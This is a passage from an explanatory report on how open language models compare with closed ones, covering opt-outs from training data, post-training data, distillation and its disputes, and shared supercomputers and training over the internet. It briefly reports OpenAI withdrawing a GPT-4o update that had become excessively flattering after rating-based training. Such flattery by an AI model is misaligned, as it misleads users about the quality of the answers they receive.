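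Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also studied FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages. Over 20% of the tokens it gathered before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Even so, the share of web text that met FineWeb-Edu's quality standard rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so the open web has not yet become worse training material by that measure.

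Blocking Common Crawl hurts open projects most because they get most of their text from it. Large companies run their own crawlers and can pay for access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements.

Search companies have a further advantage. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with several purposes, so a site that tries to block AI training may also disappear from search results. A site loses much less by blocking Common Crawl, which doesn't send it visitors. Common Crawl's older snapshots remain available, so a project willing to use them mainly loses recent text.

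### What respecting opt-outs costs

The Apertus team (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) deleted all text crawled since 2013 from websites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. They checked up to a million English and a million non-English domains, starting with those that supplied the most text. If a site had no robots.txt file, they kept its text. The rule removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages.

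The team also changed the training procedure to keep Apertus from memorising protected text. The procedure skips about 2% of tokens when it scores the model's predictions, which leaves gaps in any passage the model might otherwise learn word for word. This largely prevented Apertus from reproducing passages verbatim, even those repeated 128 times in training.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), from the same Swiss institutions, separately measured how the opt-outs affected model performance. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with the same settings. One used the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, another excluded sites that had opted out, and a third also excluded 1,158 news publishers. The models' average scores on ten general tests were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6.

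The slight lead of the model that respected opt-outs is probably noise. Without one test, Winogrande, the unrestricted model is ahead by 0.3 points. Either way, respecting opt-outs makes very little difference to the scores. Fan and colleagues think copies of the same articles and facts on other sites make up for most of what the filter removes.

They did find losses in some specialised areas. The model that respected opt-outs was worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements written to mislead it. In another experiment, they took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. Adding back the blocked medical sites in this last stage raised its score on one biomedical test from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.

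Both versions in the main experiment trained on the same number of tokens, so it did not measure the effect of having less text overall. A rough calculation suggests that this is small as well. If losing 8% of the text did as much harm as losing 8% of the training compute, the shared-methods formula from the previous section gives

ln(1 / 0.92) / ln 27 ≈ 0.025 years, or about 9 days

Apertus trailed closed models by far more than that on its one comparable test. The missing text might hurt larger models more, since they can absorb more rare facts, but Fan and colleagues lacked the resources to test this. No one has measured how much the Apertus team's licence rules for post-training data, which also excluded some material, affected performance.

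### A model trained only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile is much stricter about permission than Apertus, which used any text whose owner had not objected. Kandpal and colleagues used only text that was in the public domain or whose owner had given everyone permission to use, change and share it. They collected 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court opinions, old books, parliamentary debates and program code. They also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos.

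Checking the licences took a lot of work because people often repost protected text under a licence they have no right to grant. The team dropped several large collections for this reason. To find usable web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for open licence notices, then checked the thousand largest domains by hand. It also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed data.

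The team then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares them with Meta models of the same size that trained on as many tokens, and with a recent Alibaba model that trained on far more. The last column is the average without the two coding tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average of 9 non-coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
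| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Kandpal and colleagues conclude that their Comma models are competitive with models trained on unlicensed text using similar resources. That is fair, but Comma's lead over Meta's models comes entirely from coding, and open licences are common for code. Comma 1T scores much lower than LLaMA on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (62.6 against 76.2). Much of that knowledge is found on personal blogs and hobby pages, which rarely carry open licences.

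The Meta models date from 2023, and developers have learned to filter web text much better since then. In a smaller but more current comparison, the team trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The openly licensed text gave an average score of 40.8, the Pile 39.6 and FineWeb, a modern web collection, 43.7. Restricting the data to open licences therefore lowered the average score by about three points compared with FineWeb.

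The larger problem is that there is too little text. After filtering, the collection shrank to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the ratio Kandpal and colleagues used. They had to repeat many sources six times to reach a trillion tokens. A training run as long as the one for Apertus would go through the whole collection about 33 times, and repeating text that often brings diminishing returns. The existing supply of openly licensed text is enough for a decent small model but far too small for a modern large one.

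### Expert answers, ratings and practice environments

Post-training data is harder to get than web text because someone has to make most of it. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta paid people to compare about 1.4 million pairs of answers. Labs have since hired doctors, lawyers and experienced programmers to write questions and judge answers in their own fields.

They also buy or build practice environments, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it or an imitation of an online shop. Each comes with a program that checks whether the model has fixed the bug or placed the right order. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts such tasks thousands of times.

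Reports suggest that the leading labs spend heavily on human-made data and practice environments. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies the labs with human-made data, had earned over $1 billion in revenue in 2024. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. Neither figure is a lab's actual spending, but no community project has a budget close to that size.

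Open projects have several substitutes:

- **OpenAssistant** relied on volunteers. By spring 2023, more than 13,500 people had contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers took turns writing requests and replies, and ranked competing replies. Its conversations are still useful, and the Common Pile includes the English ones, but most volunteers couldn't supply expert medical or legal answers.
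- **Tülu 3**, which Ai2 published in November 2024, is a full set of post-training data, code and instructions. Ai2 applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and reported better average results than Meta's own post-trained versions. Because both started from the same weights, this is good evidence that an open team could match a large company's post-training at the time, although Ai2 chose the tests.
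- **Dolci** is the collection Ai2 made for Olmo 3, with data for all three kinds of post-training.
- **Open environment collections** are newer. SWE-smith, a 2025 project, produced 50,000 tasks from 128 public software projects by adding bugs that made existing tests fail. Prime Intellect, a start-up, runs a site called the Environments Hub where anyone can share environments.

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1's additional reinforcement learning made more passes over the same Dolci problems, and scores rose by over 4 points on logic puzzles and over 20 on a test of following instructions. This is some evidence that, for tasks of this kind, Ai2 ran out of computing power while its existing problems were still useful.

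That result may not hold for agents that work for hours. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but a realistic office task needs files, software, other people's messages and a reliable way to judge the result. SWE-smith could produce tasks cheaply because public code comes with tests that a program can run, but accounting and legal work rarely comes with anything similar.

DeepSeek's simulated environments suggest that software can replace some paid experts. For tasks without a single correct answer, *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes using a language model to grade each attempt against a list of criteria written for that request. The company reported results similar to GPT-5's on several reasoning tests. A university that copied the idea would avoid some labelling costs, but it would still need what DeepSeek already has, which is skilled staff to design the system and enough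 chips to train on its output.

### Records of real use

Only the company that runs a chatbot sees when its users rephrase a question, press a thumbs-down button or throw away the code it wrote. Many people conclude that popular labs will pull further and further ahead, for the following reasons:

1. A popular service collects records that its competitors can't buy or imitate.
2. Training on those records makes a model substantially better.
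3. A better model attracts more users, who produce more records.

Most user records are private, but some are public. For WildChat, researchers collected a million conversations by offering people access to ChatGPT and keeping the logs. Longpre and colleagues sampled these conversations and found that over 30% asked for creative writing and fewer than 1% concerned news. By contrast, news sites supply nearly 40% of the tokens from the largest sites in C4, a web text dataset. A developer can therefore learn from even a modest sample of conversations which tasks to train a model for, but the users sampled may be more technical than most, and the sample goes out of date.

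The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is a clear gain, but autocomplete is a narrow task, and whether a user accepts a suggestion is an unusually direct signal.

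In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had probably weakened other training signals that limited flattery. People often reward answers that please them, so developers still need other ways to tell whether an answer is good.

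Companies with few users have come close to the leading closed models, which suggests that user records are not essential. DeepSeek had only just launched its phone app when it released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users. R1 was still only about four months behind closed models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, which also had fewer users, was only about two months behind. Conversely, Meta's assistant reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, according to Mark Zuckerberg, but its Llama 4 models did not lead the field.

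These cases show that a huge audience is neither necessary to come close to the frontier nor a guarantee of success. User records could still be useful. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have benefited indirectly from other companies' users by training on the outputs of stronger models. DeepSeek also has many users now. According to Mozilla, in August 2026 it became the most requested provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

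User records may matter more for qualities that are hard to test automatically. Mozilla reports that Moonshot concedes Kimi K3 is behind in conversational polish. K3 also trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which means Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. However, K3 entered a ranking of website-building models in first place, based on votes by developers who did not know which model they were judging.

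### Which shortage matters most

For community-built models, the most serious data shortage appears to be in post-training, especially of expert-written tasks and realistic practice environments. Respecting opt-outs lowers measured scores by only a fraction of a point, and having user records has not determined which companies reach the frontier. Post-training has a much larger effect on scores, and open models are weakest on long agentic tasks, for which good practice data is most expensive.

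The evidence for this is only moderately strong, because nobody has given a community team a leading lab's practice environments and measured how much its model improved. The reported budgets show what labs were willing to pay, but don't measure how much the spending helped. More environments would also help only a team with enough compute to use them.

The evidence about pretraining text is stronger because it comes from controlled experiments, but it covers only small models under current law. If courts required a licence for all training text, closed labs could buy some of what they needed, while open projects would have little beyond the 460 billion tokens in the filtered Common Pile. That is less than a tenth of what Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

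## Learning from stronger models: Vicuna, imitation and distillation

A project that can't pay experts to write training examples can get them from someone else's model. This is called distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word once had a narrower meaning. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible answers. Customers of a closed model usually get only its text, so developers now mostly collect a teacher's answers and train the student to predict them.

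### A chatbot for $300

Vicuna, released in March 2023, convinced many people that training on a stronger model's outputs could close the gap. Students and advisers at five universities further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. According to the Vicuna Team (2023), this training took a day on eight A100 chips and cost about $300. That excludes LLaMA's pretraining, which took Meta 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many as Vicuna's training.

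To test Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and grade pairs of answers on a scale of 10. Vicuna received 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, so the team announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points when grading it next to ChatGPT but 694 when grading it next to the original LLaMA, so Vicuna's score depended on the model it was compared with. LLaMA, a base model that had no post-training and often fails to follow instructions, still got 513 points, or 74% of Vicuna's total in that comparison, which makes 92% less impressive than it sounds. The team also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, which were among Vicuna's weaknesses. Members of the team later built Chatbot Arena,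 which uses human judges.

Vicuna's training code came from Alpaca, a Stanford project announced 17 days earlier. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more examples for under $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours and less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca also made factual mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

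### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI". Fortune (2023) traces "moat" to the investor Warren Buffett, who uses it for an advantage that protects a company from competitors. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed.

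Sernau's argument began with the leak of LLaMA's weights in early March. Within weeks, outsiders had run the model on a laptop and trained it to follow instructions. A method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights, had cut the cost of adapting a model to about $100. Developers could also stack these improvements, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost its earlier ones. Sernau concluded that cheap, fast work on small models would overtake slow work on large ones, and that nobody would pay for a closed model when a free one was about as good.

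The claim that free models were about as good as closed ones rested largely on imitations of ChatGPT. Sernau cited Vicuna's near parity with Google's Bard, although he called the evaluation method suspect. He also cited Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, which people liked at least as much as ChatGPT in over half of comparisons. Both started from LLaMA. Sernau compared the few hundred dollars their developers spent with the millions Google spent on a whole model, but he left out what Meta had paid to pretrain LLaMA.

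### Raters were impressed, but test scores hardly moved

Most of Koala's developers then tested how much such models learn from ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained three base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

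On standard tests of exam questions, programming problems and factual questions, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data did not help, but using a larger base model raised scores steadily. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Further training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
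|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Grading may partly explain the lower scores after training on conversations, because it accepts only an exact match. A model that has learned to chat may give the right name inside a long sentence and get no credit. But grading can't be the whole explanation, because the multiple-choice exam scores did not improve either.

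The raters had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both ChatGPT and the imitation model compared two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge would have had trouble noticing the errors, and the study had left out programming questions because the raters couldn't check them reliably.

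Style probably transfers more easily because it is the same in every example. ChatGPT's way of organising an answer appears tens of thousands of times in the student's training data, but any particular fact may appear once or never. LLaMA had also been trained on plenty of lists and confident prose, so it only had to learn when to produce them. New knowledge requires far more text, and 150 million tokens is less than a six-thousandth of what Meta used to pretrain the model.

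The improvement from the 6,000 factual questions fits this explanation. Those questions differed from the test questions, so the model can hardly have learned many of the test answers from them. More likely, it learned to give short factual answers using what it had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as a way to draw out knowledge from pretraining. They add that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned may teach it to guess.

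They advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. That was good advice for the methods of 2023, but they had tested only simple training on ordinary chatbot answers, and they acknowledged that other ways of using a teacher model might work better.

### Copying worked-out reasoning

Reasoning models gave student models more to copy. An ordinary answer to a mathematics problem is short, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens as it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again. These methods recur across many problems, so a student can learn them from examples much as it learns a confident tone, but they also help it get the right answer.

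DeepSeek measured this in its January 2025 paper on R1. The company used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them with reasoning, and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the Qwen base models with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The scores are in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
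|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason at length | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

With the same base model, copying R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning and took far less computing. But two months later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for the reinforcement learning model in DeepSeek's experiment. Alibaba attributed its result mainly to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experiment is therefore good evidence that distillation can make a small model reason well with little computing, but weaker evidence that a small model needs distillation to do so. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

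OpenThoughts, a collaboration of university and start-up researchers, showed that an open project could improve on DeepSeek's recipe. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teacher models, and published a set of 1.2 million examples in June 2025. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this set scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size.

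Unexpectedly, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 did better on the tests. Collecting many different answers to the same question helped, but discarding answers that seemed wrong made no clear difference.

These results contradict the 2023 study less than they might seem to, because the Qwen models had much better base abilities than LLaMA. They had been pretrained on many times more text, including a lot of mathematics and code.

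### What open projects take from their teachers

Olmo 3 depends heavily on teacher models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* lists it as a model whose recipe uses OpenThoughts. For preference training, Ai2 paired good and bad Qwen answers, as Hugging Face had done for SmolLM3. The Comma models are an exception because their developers avoided text generated by language models trained on unlicensed data.

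Most of Olmo 3's teachers are open-weight models, for legal and technical reasons. DeepSeek's MIT licence permits using R1's outputs to train other models, while the terms of the main closed services prohibit using theirs to build competitors. Open weights also make on-policy distillation possible. In this method, the student writes an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, so the student learns from its own mistakes instead of from another model's solutions. Closed services mostly withhold these probabilities. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from, and points out that strong open teachers remove the need to use Claude or GPT.

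American companies learn from Chinese open models too. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese models.

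A student model can also overtake its teacher. Olmo 3.1 Think did better than Qwen 3 32B, one of its teachers, in competition mathematics, though not in science or programming. Gudibande and colleagues expected a teacher's ability to be roughly an upper limit, which is reasonable if the student only imitates. Training on the contrast between good and bad answers can take a student past the examples it started with, and so can reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

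Open-weight models used as teachers already trail the closed models. R1 was 130 days behind closed models when DeepSeek released it, and Olmo 3 came out ten months later. A model that only matched R1 at that point would have been about 14 months behind, close to the 15 to 18 months estimated for Olmo 3.1. But the difference in training compute predicts about the same lag, so the similar figures don't show that Olmo trails because of its teachers.

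### The accusations against Chinese companies

If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, then Olmo learned indirectly from closed models. OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek shortly after R1 came out in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had extracted outputs from its models through intermediaries that disguised the source of the requests.

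DeepSeek had answered the earlier suspicions when it published its R1 work in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not added such text deliberately, and denied that R1 had learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models.

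In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. DeepSeek had used more than five times as many examples to train small models on R1's outputs, so its exchanges with Claude alone could hardly explain its success.

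Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Its September report attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot from May to July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

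151 million exchanges is about 65 times the number of examples Ai2 used for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, because an agent may need hundreds of exchanges to complete one task, and developers discard many examples. But if the figure is right, Alibaba could have collected far more post-training data than any community project has.

Three US agencies went further on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six companies of industrial-scale distillation and calls it the core of their development strategy. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

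Parts of the advisory are puzzling. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of them came out after R1. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 or later, after that period ended. These models could have contributed only to later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to use under the Apache 2.0 licence. None of this disproves the main accusation, but it is a reason to treat the details with caution.

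China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors who hide their identity and break its terms. *The Distillation Panic* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" blurs this distinction, and that the confusion is now influencing proposed laws that could affect US companies building on Chinese models.

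### Can open models only follow?

Some people infer from all this that open models will always trail:

1. The best open-weight models owe much of their ability to the outputs of closed models.
2. A model trained on another model's outputs cannot become much better than its teacher.
3. Open developers have no other way to gain the same ability.

If all three claims are true, open models can come close to the frontier but never lead it. Olmo's results against Qwen 3 32B are evidence against the claim about teachers, at least when reinforcement learning follows the imitation. Most of the disagreement is about how much open developers depend on closed models now, and what they would do without them.

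Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open models probably keep up in large part by distilling closed ones. But he expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because models trained that way learn mainly from their own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the outputs of frontier models an excellent starting point for training a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main driver of progress at Chinese labs and that losing them would not massively hamper those labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing them would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups that lack the data of a large technology company.

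DeepSeek's R1 work supports Lambert on mathematics. Before R1, the company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI was showing users only summaries of its o1 model's reasoning at the time, so DeepSeek could not have collected the full text through the normal service. The base model may have learned something from ChatGPT answers on the web, but ordinary answers contained little of this kind of reasoning.

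The case is weaker for work that a program can't check. A company training a model to write legal advice needs a way to grade its attempts, and a stronger model makes a better grader. Closed models can also write practice tasks. The NSA, CISA and FBI list reinforcement learning among the capabilities that Moonshot extracted. Reinforcement learning may therefore change what developers take from closed models without making them independent of them.

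The accusations also do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes notes. The number of exchanges indicates how much data a company could have collected, but not how much its model improved. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, and call the effect of distillation only "plausibly significant".

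Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, propose measuring how far a model has been distilled by testing whether it can be led to identify itself as another company's model and how closely its answers resemble another model's. By these measures, most of the well-known models they tested appeared heavily distilled. But a model can resemble another without matching its ability. The imitation models of 2023 would have looked heavily distilled too, although they had gained almost nothing on standard tests.

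DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 trailed closed models by two or three months less than predicted from their estimated training compute. Distillation or good engineering could explain the difference, but the prediction is too rough to rule out chance.

A direct test would be to train the same base model twice with the same compute, once with data from closed models and once without. DeepSeek made a similar comparison using Qwen 32B, but that model was small and the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. The companies that could run the experiment at full size have little reason to publish the result, particularly if it showed that they depended on data they were not allowed to use.

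In October 2026, Anthropic reported early results showing that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This may provide an indirect test of whether Chinese developers depend on Claude, because their lag should now grow if they do. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, but Moonshot had finished it by 23 October, so much of its training data probably predates the safeguards. Models trained in 2027 will be better evidence, although their developers could switch to other closed models or rely more on their own. Any slowdown would also affect community-built projects, because most of their teacher models come from these Chinese companies.

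## Pooling computers: public machines and training over the internet

No university can buy as much computing power as a leading lab, but universities, governments and private owners of chips have a lot of hardware between them. A government can buy a supercomputer and share it among researchers, as France did with the machine used for BLOOM. Owners can also link machines in different places over the internet.

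### Alps, a supercomputer with many users

The Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps, which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs for scientists in many fields, including weather and climate researchers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a 200-gigabit-per-second network link. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), training the largest Apertus model took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed for Olmo 3, that would cost about $12 million.

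Each Alps chip processed 723 tokens per second when training Apertus, compared with 1,960 for each H100 that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. But Apertus has 70 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 32 billion, so each token took more than twice as much calculation. Allowing for this, an Alps chip did about 80% as much useful work per second as an H100. A shared public machine can therefore train a large model almost as efficiently as a dedicated AI cluster.

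Reaching that speed took a lot of engineering. Servers kept crashing because the version of Linux that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained a bug that programmers had fixed in 2022. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the team moved its training data to faster drives. When the project fetched robots.txt files from huge numbers of websites, the traffic looked like an attack and set off alarms at internet providers. If the providers had blocked CSCS, they would have disrupted other scientists' work at the centre.

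The team went back to Alps to add images and audio to the models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips. For about two weeks, a different project needed the entire machine, so Apertus could train only on nights and weekends. Failures and scheduling split the longest stage of training into 65 jobs, averaging seven hours each. CSCS allocated 9 million chip-hours over the whole project, but only about 2 million appear in the logs of the main training runs. The rest includes experiments, post-training and testing.

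Even all of Alps would be a modest machine for a leading lab. At the speed measured for Apertus, each chip performs about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so repeating that run would take

6.6 × 10^25 / (10,752 × 3 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^7 seconds, or almost eight months

Training a model with as much compute as xAI used for Grok 4 would take almost five years on the machine, and nobody else could use it during that time.

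### Grants of machine time in Europe and the United States

OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, has no supercomputer of its own, so it has to apply for time on those of EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states run supercomputers together. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* describes several kinds of grant, from short tests to large research projects. Grants also have time limits. A project to improve a Basque language model received 129,621 server-hours on Spain's MareNostrum 5 for six months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*. With four chips per server, that is about half the chip-hours Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3.

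OpenEuroLLM won 1.5 million chip-hours on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer, to use within a year. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a much larger grant of over 10 million chip-hours on four machines. Ten million chip-hours would cover one and two-thirds training runs like Apertus's, with nothing left over for experiments. Some of the machines also have older, slower chips than Alps, and the four are in different countries, so the project can't simply run them as one. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), project coordinator Jan Hajič called securing more compute for the final models a significant remaining challenge.

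OpenEuroLLM has since released its first official model. Its paper, *Prelude 9B*, describes a base model trained on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. By the rule of thumb, training it took 5.5 × 10^23 operations, half as many as Olmo 3 took.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government machines and on computers that companies have donated. It divides that time among hundreds of research and teaching projects, which helps academic work in general but doesn't give any one team enough to train a large model.

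The programme led by Ai2 concentrates its money on one team. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The first machines, managed by the company Cirrascale, began operating near Austin, Texas, in May 2026, GeekWire reported. Ai2 has not said how many chips the cluster has, but describes it as designed for effective use and sharing "rather than relying on raw scale".

The programme's budget gives a rough idea of what it could do. Ai2's estimate for the computing behind Olmo 3 was $2.75 million, and

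$152 million / $2.75 million ≈ 55

GPT-5 took about 60 times as much compute as Olmo 3. If the programme spent its whole budget on chips at the rate paid for Olmo 3's, it could pay for almost one training run the size of GPT-5's. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the money also has to cover experiments. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes to exploratory work. At that share, about $27 million would remain for final runs, enough for ten the size of Olmo 3's.

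### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Private owners have far more chips than these programmes, but most of those chips have only an ordinary internet connection. In standard training, such as Olmo 3's, all the servers must average their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, before any of them can start the next step.

A gradient contains one number per parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 32-bit numbers, each server sends about 320 gigabits per step and receives as much back:

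2 × 10 billion × 32 bits = 640 gigabits

One of Alps's 200-gigabit links could carry these gradients in 3.2 seconds, and engineers avoid much of that delay by sending some gradients while the chips calculate others. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the same exchange takes about three hours. Training on a trillion tokens in batches of 8 million requires 125,000 steps, so the participants would spend 42 years exchanging gradients. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI's estimate is 5,000 years.

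### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Google DeepMind researchers found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each participant train alone for a long time between exchanges. One round works as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own part of the text for a fixed number of ordinary steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
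3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which shows how far its training has moved every weight.
4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the starting weights once, and begin the next round from the result.

The shared update has a simple form:

new weights = starting weights − α × average difference

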